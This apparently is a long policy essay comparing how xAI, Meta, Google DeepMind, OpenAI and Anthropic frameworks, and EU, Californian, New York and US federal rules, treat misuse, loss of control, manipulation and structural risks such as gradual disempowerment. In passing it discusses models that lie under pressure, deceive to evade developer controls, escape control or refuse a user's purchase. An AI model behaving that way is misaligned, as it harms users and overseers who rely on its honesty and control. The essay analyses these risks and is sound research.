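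To guard against loss of control, xAI measured whether its models deceived or flattered users, trained them to be honest, and instructed them not to mislead anyone. It required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Instructing a model not to deceive people is also a weak safeguard if the model does not follow instructions.

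AI Lab Watch had criticized the August version in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. It argued that even a company that believes its model is aligned should limit the damage the model could do if that belief is wrong. It preferred Google DeepMind's plan to restrict and monitor models, and Anthropic's use of alignment audits. It also complained that xAI did not mention its internal use of models.

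xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June, covers more risks but is much harder to check. It follows the European code in listing four domains: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The measures against cyberattacks are stronger, with filters and monitoring as well as refusals. For loss of control, xAI adds tests of agents in isolated environments but still has no specific rules for internal use. It describes the escape of a superintelligent system as "speculation".

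xAI's framework no longer includes the two numerical limits or the names of the tests. xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it publishes no tiers. The same phrase appears in OpenAI's compliance document from May, which does set out tiers for three of its four categories. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a framework is harder to break if it sets no numerical limits.

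xAI defines harmful manipulation in the same words as Google DeepMind but gives it no threshold and no measures of its own. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control each get a section on how xAI addresses them, and manipulation does not. A reader who saw only the list of domains might think that xAI had gone further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, when in practice it has mostly adopted a label.

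The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices more broadly, raised Meta from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

### Structural risk in the three frameworks

Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind uses the term "structural risk". It says that models which automate AI research may increase "misalignment, misuse and structural risks" and reduce society's ability to manage AI. Its measures are protection against theft, monitoring, alignment training and similar safeguards. These may prevent a thief or a misaligned model from speeding up AI progress further, but they do not help legislatures keep up with that progress.

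In February 2025, the company acknowledged this problem, writing that such models might require further measures so that "social institutions continue to be able to adapt" and that it was researching how to respond. The later versions omit this passage and contain no findings from the research.

Meta comes closer to describing a structural risk in its list of dangers to study further. As organizations rely more on AI, their staff may lose the skills to check its decisions, until people can no longer intervene effectively when something goes wrong. Meta notes that this could happen gradually and throughout society, which makes it similar to the gradual disempowerment that Google DeepMind's technical paper set aside. So far, Meta expects to need new kinds of tests and monitoring, including some that cover how its own staff use its models. Studying its own staff could reveal a loss of skills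 at Meta, but not in hospitals or governments.

xAI's December framework had a section on "Operational and Societal Risks", but it was mainly about transparency, outside review and information security. Its main idea for society at large was to explore AI tools that help people sort through inaccurate or biased material. The June version has no such section.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
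| Misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Cyberattacks, mass fraud, and chemical and biological weapons; nuclear and radiological weapons deferred | Weapons and cyberattacks in detail |
| Misalignment | Covered together with automated AI research | Covered under loss of control | Covered under loss of control, without published limits |
| Manipulation | Exploratory threshold for misuse | Left out by silence, except for fraud | Named as a domain, but silence on specific measures |
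| Structural risk | Named as an effect of automated research; an earlier deferral has disappeared, leaving silence on how to help society adapt | Declared exclusion of gradual harm, which Meta leaves to its other processes; deferral of the gradual loss of human oversight | Left out by silence |

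## What governments are asked to take on and what they have taken on

The safety frameworks contain no plan for structural risk, and the companies that discuss it elsewhere mostly leave it to governments and society. In 2023, their requests amounted to little more than OpenAI's hope for a global conversation. In 2026, OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each published a long list of requests to governments. Lawmakers have acted mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which most companies already cover in their own policies. Lawmakers have done much less about jobs, power and competition between developers.

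### What OpenAI and Amodei ask for

OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" in April. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, describes it as a 13-page paper covering subjects from the tax system to the length of the workday. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the proposals. Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential" followed in June, with an Anthropic proposal for a law on testing models and a policy framework for job displacement.

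| Problem | OpenAI's proposals | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their jobs or earn less | Support that expands automatically in a crisis; benefits that workers keep when they change jobs; more jobs in care and education; help with starting a business; a say in how employers use AI | Better statistics; wage insurance; tax incentives for keeping staff; training grants; help with matching workers to jobs; long-term income support if necessary |
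| A few people receive most of the gains | A Public Wealth Fund; higher taxes on capital and AI profits; better pay or shorter hours; affordable access to AI | Taxes on relevant companies or capital gains; investment accounts for everyone |
| Models enable attacks or escape control | Tools to detect misuse; audits of a few highly capable models; plans for containing a dangerous system; incident reports | Compulsory outside testing; government power to block a release; security standards; incident reports |
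| Governments abuse AI | Legal and technical limits on government use | Accountability rules for autonomous weapons and a ban on using them at home; limits on buying personal data in bulk; a right to AI advice in disputes with the state |
| AI companies become too powerful | Company structures that protect the public interest; public input into how AI systems behave | More separation of power inside companies |
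| People cannot tell what to trust | Ways to verify where AI output comes from and who is accountable for it | None |
| Countries do not cooperate | An international network of AI institutes | A coalition of democracies that shares chips and safety standards and denies chips to adversaries |
| The benefits arrive too slowly | A larger power grid; more AI-equipped laboratories | Faster approval of new medicines |

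*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them and had received more than 400 responses by June. Goldman reports that critics saw the proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". This criticism had some merit in April, when OpenAI asked lawmakers only to prepare for a future in which a "narrow set" of models would need compulsory audits, but by September it was asking for mandatory national rules. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, thought the paper more visionary than anything politicians had produced, but warned that a large technology company's proposals will probably serve its own interests.

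The Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. OpenAI leaves open where the money would come from. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain valuation, which they would pay in shares. If the fund kept all these shares for ten years, it would own between a fifth and a quarter of each company. This tax would considerably change who owns the AI economy, but it is not part of OpenAI's formal proposal.

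OpenAI's list proposes expanding support for workers when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but gives no figures. These thresholds would work much like the capability thresholds in a safety framework, except that a government would measure the economy and pay for the response. For example, extra benefits might begin in any occupation that had lost a tenth of its jobs within a year.

Amodei wants to slow job losses first and provide long-term income support if the losses are large and permanent. One of his measures is wage insurance, which pays people who move to a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. If AI displaced a million workers a year and each earned $20,000 less for five years, insuring their full losses would cost about $100 billion a year from the fifth year on. Amodei thinks governments should readily accept such costs, because AI will probably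 also make the economy more productive.

He considers it even more important that people can still find meaning, purpose and agency. But he says that policy can't address this directly and that it is for "society as a whole" to work out, without naming anyone in particular who should be responsible.

Amodei's demands on developers are firmer. He compares powerful models to airplanes and wants outside experts to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model. He insists that this power should cover only those four dangers and that the law should protect companies against political favoritism. Limiting the power is a sensible precaution, since a government that could block models for their effects on society might punish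 a company whose assistant criticized it. But the limit also means that the government could not use this power to block a model because of its effect on jobs or the balance of power.

Amodei is fairly specific about limits on governments. He suggests, for instance, that a court or legal panel might have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that anyone facing legal action by the state would have access to AI at least as capable as the state's. He says much less about limits on AI companies, and his main example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

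Neither list contains a measure that would directly slow the race between American developers. Mandatory testing would help a little, since a careless company could no longer save time by skipping it. The two companies ask for a slower pace in other documents, such as OpenAI's proposal for shared capability checks. Anthropic's policy addresses its industry-wide recommendations to other developers.

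### The European code

The European Union has the broadest legal definition of the dangers. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk can involve harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", but it must come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and be able to spread widely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets tasks for developers based on this definition. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act.

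Developers that sign the code must always consider four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks, which include accidents as well as attacks.
- *Loss of control*, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

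Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to economic security, democratic processes and public mental health, and risks from concentration of power. Mass unemployment could therefore qualify, but only if a developer included it in its own list of systemic risks.

Unlike OpenAI's criteria, the European code treats speed and irreversibility only as "contributing characteristics", so slow harm is not automatically excluded. The code also considers factors outside the model, such as how many businesses use it and how it interacts with other AI systems. A developer could therefore consider the danger of many banks depending on one model, which is hard to measure under OpenAI's framework. But the risk must still be specific to the most advanced models, and a developer could argue that unemployment is not, because cheaper models replace workers too.

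The open-ended part of the code has had little visible effect so far. OpenAI's compliance document and xAI's framework both list exactly the four compulsory risks. The companies may have privately considered and rejected others, but they do not report any.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and passed much of the problem to society. Three months later, the European Commission published a code that requires developers to assess manipulation, returning part of the problem to the companies.

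### Why California and New York leave out slow harm

California's SB 53 adopted the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks. In the findings included in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature notes that the major developers already did this voluntarily but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. It also describes the danger as catastrophic risk from "malicious uses and malfunctions", which is close to the companies' division into misuse and misalignment.

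SB 53 covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if the model did one of a few listed things, such as evading control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts these catastrophic risks with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

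Slow job loss would fall outside this definition even without the single-incident rule, because a model that does bookkeeping well is not doing anything on the list. Lost wages probably do not count as damage to property either. OpenAI's criteria would include a slow harm if nobody could remedy it. California's law makes no such exception, although its minimum level of harm is far lower than OpenAI's.

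The list of acts also excludes some sudden harm. It would not cover a flaw in a shared model that stopped payments across a country, or an AI agent that caused a fatal power cut because nobody had given it a maintenance record, since neither system would have attacked anyone or evaded control. Structural risks and honest mistakes thus fall outside the definition, as they do in Google DeepMind's technical plan. Persuasion counts mainly when it is a form of theft, such as an unsupervised model tricking people out of their savings, and even then only if one incident causes losses of more than $1 billion.

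SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. One state could hardly regulate that activity, but the exclusion means the law does not address the surveillance and autonomous weapons that worry Amodei. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so it may bring more companies under the law, but the legislature would have to add more kinds of harm on its own initiative.

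New York has copied these limits. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks.

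New York's main additions are faster incident reporting and enforcement measures. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public cannot request these reports under the state's public records law. California also exempts its incident reports but will publish an anonymized summary each year. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law.

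These laws do only a little about competition. A developer large enough to be covered can no longer gain an advantage by refusing to publish a framework. But each company still decides how strict its framework is, so it can weaken the safeguards if it publishes and justifies the change.

### The federal government

The federal government has so far acted mainly through the president, and mainly on cybersecurity. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model is covered. Within weeks, the government had used this system to influence the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

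The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic" federal ban that same month on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

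Amodei had asked for a government that could stop a dangerous release, and in practice he seems to have got one. But he also wanted assessments by qualified outsiders and protection against arbitrary decisions. Arbitrary decisions are hard to check for when the test is classified and the framework is secret. The order directly covers only one of his four dangers, and does not deal with jobs or the power of AI companies.

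Members of Congress have proposed more general rules. A bipartisan House proposal from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Apparently, neither had become law by early December.

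A federal law that overrides state laws could affect more than safety frameworks. Brookings sees state policies as promising building blocks for economic security, such as rules that keep people involved when employers automate work, and a "right to retraining". Depending on how Congress worded it, the federal law might remove some of the few measures that deal with AI and jobs and put nothing in their place.

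### An international report with no power to act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats systemic risks as a separate category. More than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, contributed to it under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It summarizes the evidence for governments but does not recommend policies, and no government has to respond to it.

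The category of systemic risks has become much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included the dominance of a few AI companies and warned that it could make societies more vulnerable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that first edition, also lists labor markets, the global divide in AI research, the environment, privacy and copyright. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has sections on only two systemic risks, labor markets and human autonomy.

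The report now covers only risks from the most advanced AI, and it states that it no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects. It leaves these broader concerns to other work that it aims to complement, including that of a United Nations scientific panel, which is also an advisory body. Market concentration no longer has its own section either, but the report does not list it among its examples of excluded topics.

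Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the findings on the two remaining risks, which concern employment and autonomy. Demand had fallen for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, but newer research had found no significant effect on overall employment. Junior workers in some occupations might already be affected. The concern about autonomy is that relying on AI may change how people practice and keep their skills. Meta also identified this as a problem for further study.

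These mixed findings give governments a reason to wait. But the experts also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Governments could partly avoid this dilemma by passing a law now that expands unemployment support only if job losses pass a threshold. They would spend very little unless that happened.

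### Which handovers have worked

The clearest success is the safety framework, which METR developed, companies tried, and California and New York then made compulsory for large developers. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass both laws and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Legislators had working examples to copy, and the companies that already published frameworks had few new costs to object to.

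Incident reporting, previously voluntary, also became a legal duty in California in January, three months before OpenAI included it in its list. The state counts deception by a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, when the model was trying to get around its developer's controls and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI proposes a broader system in which companies also report near misses.

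Companies have no comparable practice on structural risks for lawmakers to copy. The closest is probably measurement. Anthropic's Economic Index shows how people use its models, and Amodei wants governments to do more with employment data that companies don't have. Governments could agree to this fairly easily, but it would not replace lost wages.

The table below concentrates on rules for AI developers. General laws on employment, competition and elections also cover parts of these problems.

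| Problem | Who was asked | What exists in law in December 2026 | What apparently has no taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Governments, by OpenAI and Amodei | Ordinary unemployment support and some early state policies; "economic security" is an optional example in the EU code; SB 53 and RAISE do not cover it | Deciding when extra support should start and who should pay for it |
| Concentration of power | Governments and AI companies, by OpenAI and Amodei | Ordinary competition and constitutional law; an optional example in the EU code; SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity | Binding limits on an AI company's own leaders, and a US federal law on government use like the one Amodei proposes |
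| Competition between developers | Other developers, governments and a possible international organization | Shared duties to publish and follow a framework in California, and in New York from January | Setting a common pace or minimum safeguards, and checking that every developer keeps to them |
| Mass persuasion | Society, by OpenAI | Developers that sign the EU code must assess harmful manipulation; SB 53 and RAISE cover little beyond large-scale theft | Deciding how persuasive a model may be, and dealing with gradual effects on a whole country |
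| Gradual loss of human influence | Society as a whole, with no institution named | No specific duty in SB 53 or RAISE; the EU code covers loss of control over a model, but not people slowly handing over decisions | Measuring the loss across a society and deciding when to act |

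## Arguments for and against leaving structural risks out

Governments have not taken up several of the structural problems that developers handed to them, so it matters whether the developers had good reasons. Four arguments support leaving these problems out:

- A plan should group problems that share solutions.
- A developer should work where it has most effect.
- Choices about society are not a company's to make.
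- Outsiders can check a narrow promise more easily than a broad one.

All four arguments have some force, but an argument can justify a paper's narrow scope without justifying a narrow company strategy.

### Grouping problems by their solutions

Google DeepMind's technical safety paper groups risks by the measures that reduce them and leaves out structural risks partly because they have no common remedy. This grouping gives each team a task that suits its skills and shows readers which risk each measure is meant to prevent.

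Treating the risks separately works well only if a team can reduce one without increasing another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, doubt that alignment teams can. An AGI far more capable than people may take power from humanity if it pursues goals its designers did not want. But if it is aligned with their goals, they could use it to dominate everyone else, and so could anyone who stole it.

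How serious this tradeoff is depends on the techniques. In principle, developers could align a system with everyone's interests, leaving no outsiders for it to harm. In practice, many techniques work for whoever applies them. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to someone planning a poisoning, unless its training to avoid harm holds up, and a little further training can undo that safeguard. Researchers can make a model more honest by inserting patterns into its internal activity, but the same method can make it more dishonest. The ability to correct a system's goals protects people if developers get those goals wrong at first, but it also lets someone who steals the system change them.

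Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some technical approaches may reduce or avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behavior stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to trick without making it easier to steer. But a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to fix. They also recommend AI control methods like those in Google DeepMind's second line of defense. More generally, they propose "worst-case AI safety", a search for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over what a system does.

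They are more confident about social measures. Slowing a race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments, clarifying who is liable for harm and checking customers' identities would plausibly reduce both misuse and takeover. Exceptions include publishing a model's weights, which makes misuse easier but also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

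Google DeepMind's plan covers both misuse and misalignment, so the tradeoff between them does not by itself show that the plan should also cover structural risk. But the measures that most clearly avoid the tradeoff concern competition and law, which the plan leaves out. By the researchers' own rule, the plan should include a measure that helps with both of its main areas.

A defender of the division can reply that specialists do not have to write about everything their work affects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask only that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether a technique could help malicious people. They looked at just a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative". A team can therefore still specialise in one area, although their objection undermines the idea that the areas are independent.

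*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a harder problem for the division because it makes alignment depend on social arrangements. It assumes that AI variants which keep more resources spread at the expense of those that keep fewer. Suppose aligned systems leave 10% of resources to people. A misaligned variant that keeps everything will spread unless its expected penalty is at least 10% of resources. If inspectors catch half of the offenders, the penalty must be at least 20%. The paper does not prove its assumptions, but if they hold, alignment produced by training in a laboratory will not last without inspectors and courts outside it.

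### Working where a developer has most effect

OpenAI says it bases its risk mitigation partly on how much it can affect each risk. Few people outside the leading developers can train and test the most capable models, but many economists and officials can work on social policy.

Technical work can also help with structural problems. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) puts technical safety first among the measures that would help in most bad scenarios, partly because governments need trustworthy AI to oversee other uses of AI. Barak has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but writes that he represents neither.

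People may also be able to manage the social side later. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an optimistic view in which people and institutions coordinate their use of powerful AI without new technical tools. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem.

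Even so, the rule supports putting most of a company's effort into technical work, not all of it, because the choice should depend on how much the next person would achieve. Suppose a company has 300 alignment researchers, and one more would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If the first person to study how the company's releases affect its rivals would reduce it by 0.003 points, the company should hire that person, even if misalignment is the greater danger and most of its staff are better at working on it.

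The main objection to leaving structural risks out is that developers help create the competition they call structural. They choose their own release dates, how much to spend on computing power and which laws to support. Critch and Krueger explain that technical success can itself lead to competition, because once somebody builds a powerful system that does what its user wants, its creators have a reason to sell copies and other groups have a reason to build their own. OpenAI accepted in 2023 that a release could accelerate a race, and Amodei has said much the same about being ahead of competitors.

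Anthropic's collective-action argument is the natural reply, since a company that holds back alone may fall behind. This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against steps that put a company at less of a disadvantage, such as supporting a law that would also bind its rivals. A race between five equal companies may pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk because restraint by any one of them would change little, even though the race consists entirely of their decisions. Passing the test would show that no one company can end the race, but each could still be partly responsible for it.

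### When every system does what its user wants

Critch and Krueger sort cases by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. They found that most technical safety research had concentrated on one person instructing one system. Solving that case would probably lead quickly to many people using many systems, with combined effects that nobody had chosen. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that resulted from competing firms' use of trading algorithms. They do not claim to know whether people would cope with such effects, but they think it wise to study them in technical detail before the problem becomes urgent.

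Solving alignment can make a structural problem worse. In an invented example, ten insurers each consider letting AI handle all their claims. Every insurer that does so stops training claims assessors. All ten recruit assessors from the same pool when a system fails or a customer goes to court, so each insurer that stops training adds $0.6 million a year to the costs of every company in the group.

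| Per insurer, per year | Unreliable AI | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the AI doing things the insurer did not want | $6 million | $1 million |
| Gain from switching, whatever the others do | –$1.6 million | $3.4 million |
| Result if all ten switch, compared with none | –$7 million | –$2 million |

No insurer switches if the AI is unreliable. If it is aligned, each insurer gains $3.4 million from its own switch, so all of them switch. Together they destroy $6 million worth of expertise for each company, which leaves each $2 million worse off than if none had switched. An aligned system might well warn its owner about this, but the owner would still do better by switching, whatever the other nine insurers did.

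Alignment could also make the same problem easier to solve. The insurers could agree to keep training assessors, which would save each of them $2 million a year compared with everyone switching. But an inspector would have to read their confidential files, and if each insurer expected leaks to cost it $3 million, they would refuse to sign. A trustworthy AI inspector could read everything, report only violations and keep no memory of the rest. Barak suggests similar monitors for classified government work. If the AI inspector cost each insurer $0.5 million, each would gain $1.5 million from the agreement, provided the expected penalty for cheating exceeded $3.4 million. A misaligned inspector would be useless because no insurer could rely on its reports. Somebody would still have to negotiate the agreement, and competition law would have to allow it.

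*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to a whole society. People keep economies and governments working in their interests partly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need them. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

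If AI replaces people in these roles, people lose both kinds of influence. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that do not. Amodei also warns that governments then have less reason to listen to their citizens. Some governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens. The loss would be easy to miss, because people might remain rich for a while and economic growth might look excellent. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

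According to Kulveit and colleagues, this can happen while "each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such a smooth decline unlikely. He objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and that it leaves out organized resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why people might not notice the decline and stop it. They argue that the pressures reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. They may underestimate how hard voters would fight back. But Jedlička's criticism is no reason to leave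 structural risks out of a safety plan, because he expects serious social conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists.

Another possible solution is to give everyone a personal AI representative that is loyal only to them. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help somewhat, but expects companies and governments to have representatives too, usually more powerful ones. Today a citizen who sues a large company at least faces other people. In future, the citizen's cheap model might face the best model the company can afford. A company's AI systems could also coordinate more easily than those of millions of individuals with different aims. He concludes that people also need something like a state that is committed to empowering them.

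### Choices that belong to society

One argument for leaving structural risks out is that nobody elected the leaders of AI companies. If OpenAI decided how much unemployment to accept in exchange for growth, or Anthropic decided how governments should use AI, a few executives would be making choices that affect everyone. Barak writes that decisions about AI in government should come from "the democratic process, not AI labs". He would not want a model to leak classified information even to expose wrongdoing, because he thinks it undemocratic for developers to give their systems that power.

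However, developers can't avoid making some choices for other people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because doing so would violate its rules. If the refusal is coercion, the people who wrote the rules are responsible, since the AI is only their instrument. Whether it is coercion depends on the circumstances. A user who can easily switch to another assistant presumably has little to complain about, but one whose employer, bank and doctor all use the same model has much more.

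A company can also address a structural risk without deciding what society should do about it. For example, it can publish evidence that its customers are replacing junior staff, and leave a parliament to decide whether to help those workers. Respect for democracy is a good reason not to impose a solution, but it does not justify withholding information or ignoring the effects of the company's own products.

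Handing structural risks over to others also requires an institution that can manage them. Barak is fairly confident that economic inequality will be addressed, because he thinks voters in a democracy would force the government to act. He is less confident that democracy will survive, because legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a successful remedy may weaken democracy. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that has less need of them.

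In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit calls a proposal a "shell game" if it always leaves the hard part to some component nobody is examining. A company does something similar when it leaves structural risk to governments without asking whether they can manage it.

### Promises that outsiders can check

One argument for leaving structural risks out is that developers cannot make useful promises about them. Outside testers can check whether a model refuses to help a novice make a pathogen, as its developer promised. But if a developer promised that AI would not increase inequality, nobody could tell whether it had kept its word, since inequality might also rise because of a tax cut or fall because of a recession. Vague promises can also earn a company praise without changing anything it does.

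OpenAI applies this reasoning when it requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it. Barak similarly wants people to tailor restrictions on AI to "specific measurable risks", though he is not writing about companies' promises.

But a promise about structural risk can be just as precise if it concerns the company's own conduct. For example, outsiders could see when OpenAI's cap on investors' returns ended. With access to Anthropic's records, they could also check whether the company waited the promised 14 days before using certain new models in research.

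Researchers are also learning to measure some structural harms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models, and argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before competing with AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues think a whole society's loss of influence is hard to measure because there is often nothing outside the system to compare it with. Still, a developer could promise to publish a yearly study of its own users without promising particular results.

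More seriously, a company might keep every precise promise and still contribute to a disaster. Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be a "hot mess", a combination of many factors with no single cause. He compares this to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict. He gives no probability for this guess, and thinks things will more likely than not go well.

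In his rough example, people blame AI for job losses, and public opposition slows data center construction. Companies give scarce computing power to their most profitable customers, which increases inequality. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and restricts all new models. The most capable AI remains in laboratories and national security agencies, China starts its own secret program, and eventually one side attacks while it believes it has a temporary lead.

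Most of these events would fall below the thresholds in a safety framework, at least until the war. Restricting the models after the attack is a remedy for one danger that worsens another, since it encourages secrecy and an arms race. A developer could not reasonably write a test for every such combination of events, but it could look for remedies that conflict. For Barak, the main conflict is between controlling access to AI, which makes misuse harder, and spreading access, which prevents a few people from gaining too much power.

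### A narrow paper and a narrow strategy

A narrow paper is justified if it groups problems by their solutions, makes claims that others can check, and says what it leaves out. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), for example, sets aside approaches that treat safety as partly social "to keep the analysis focused", but calls them promising parts of a wider defense. Critch and Krueger cover a much broader subject but leave out new weapons that AI might help people invent, and they say that omitting an issue is not a judgment of its importance. Google DeepMind's stated exclusions are defensible for the same reasons.

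A company needs stronger reasons, because it goes on selling models, lobbying and competing whether or not its safety documents mention the consequences. The arguments about effectiveness and democracy come closer to justifying a narrow strategy, but they depend on facts that the company would have to establish. To leave a structural risk out of its strategy altogether, it should be able to show at least one of three things:

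- Nothing it could reasonably do would make much difference to the risk.
- Somebody else has the power to deal with the risk and is doing so.
- The problem can safely wait.

A small developer could plausibly show that it has little effect on national unemployment, but a company that sells AI companions could not say the same about its users' loneliness. Competition between leading developers is the hardest risk to justify leaving out, because each of them contributes to the race, no authority sets a common pace, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now say that slowing down is becoming urgent.

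## Whether readers notice what is left out

Google DeepMind's exclusions are defensible partly because its researchers declare them, but a declaration only helps people who see it. An experiment could measure how many do by giving some people a safety document and others a news article about it, then asking both groups which dangers the company plans to address. Press coverage is weaker evidence because writers may understand more than they report. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is still a good case for studying press coverage, since it declares its main exclusions clearly and several outlets covered it within days.

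### From "out of scope" to "a deeper focus"

The 145-page paper begins with a one-paragraph abstract and a summary of about ten pages. In the abstract, the researchers name the four risk areas and write that they "focus on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment". A reader who stops there learns the paper's focus, but not that it has no real plan for the other two areas, mistakes and structural risks. In the summary, the researchers say that those two are out of scope, explain why, and add that technical work without governance is "only half of the picture".

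*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post in which Google DeepMind announced the paper, describes a "systematic and comprehensive approach" that explores all four areas, "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment". This is literally true, because the paper briefly discusses mistakes and structural risks. But "deeper" suggests that those areas get a lighter version of the same treatment, and nothing else in the post corrects that impression. The post gives misuse and misalignment their own sections and does not mention the other two areas again. It also calls international coordination on governance critical without saying that the paper leaves governance out. A shorter notice from Google (2025) links to the blog post and mentions neither the four areas nor the exclusions.

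The post also simplifies the definition of misuse to a person deliberately using AI "for harmful purposes", which would include a developer. The paper's definition leaves out harm that the developer intends. Dragan and colleagues presumably wanted an easily read definition, but someone who read only the post could not have noticed the difference.

### Six accounts of the paper

Five news articles and newsletters covered Google DeepMind's safety plan for a wider audience: Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*; Fortune's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025); SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025); The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*; and Clark's *Import AI 407*. Zvi Mowshowitz also wrote a long commentary, *On Google's Safety Plan*.

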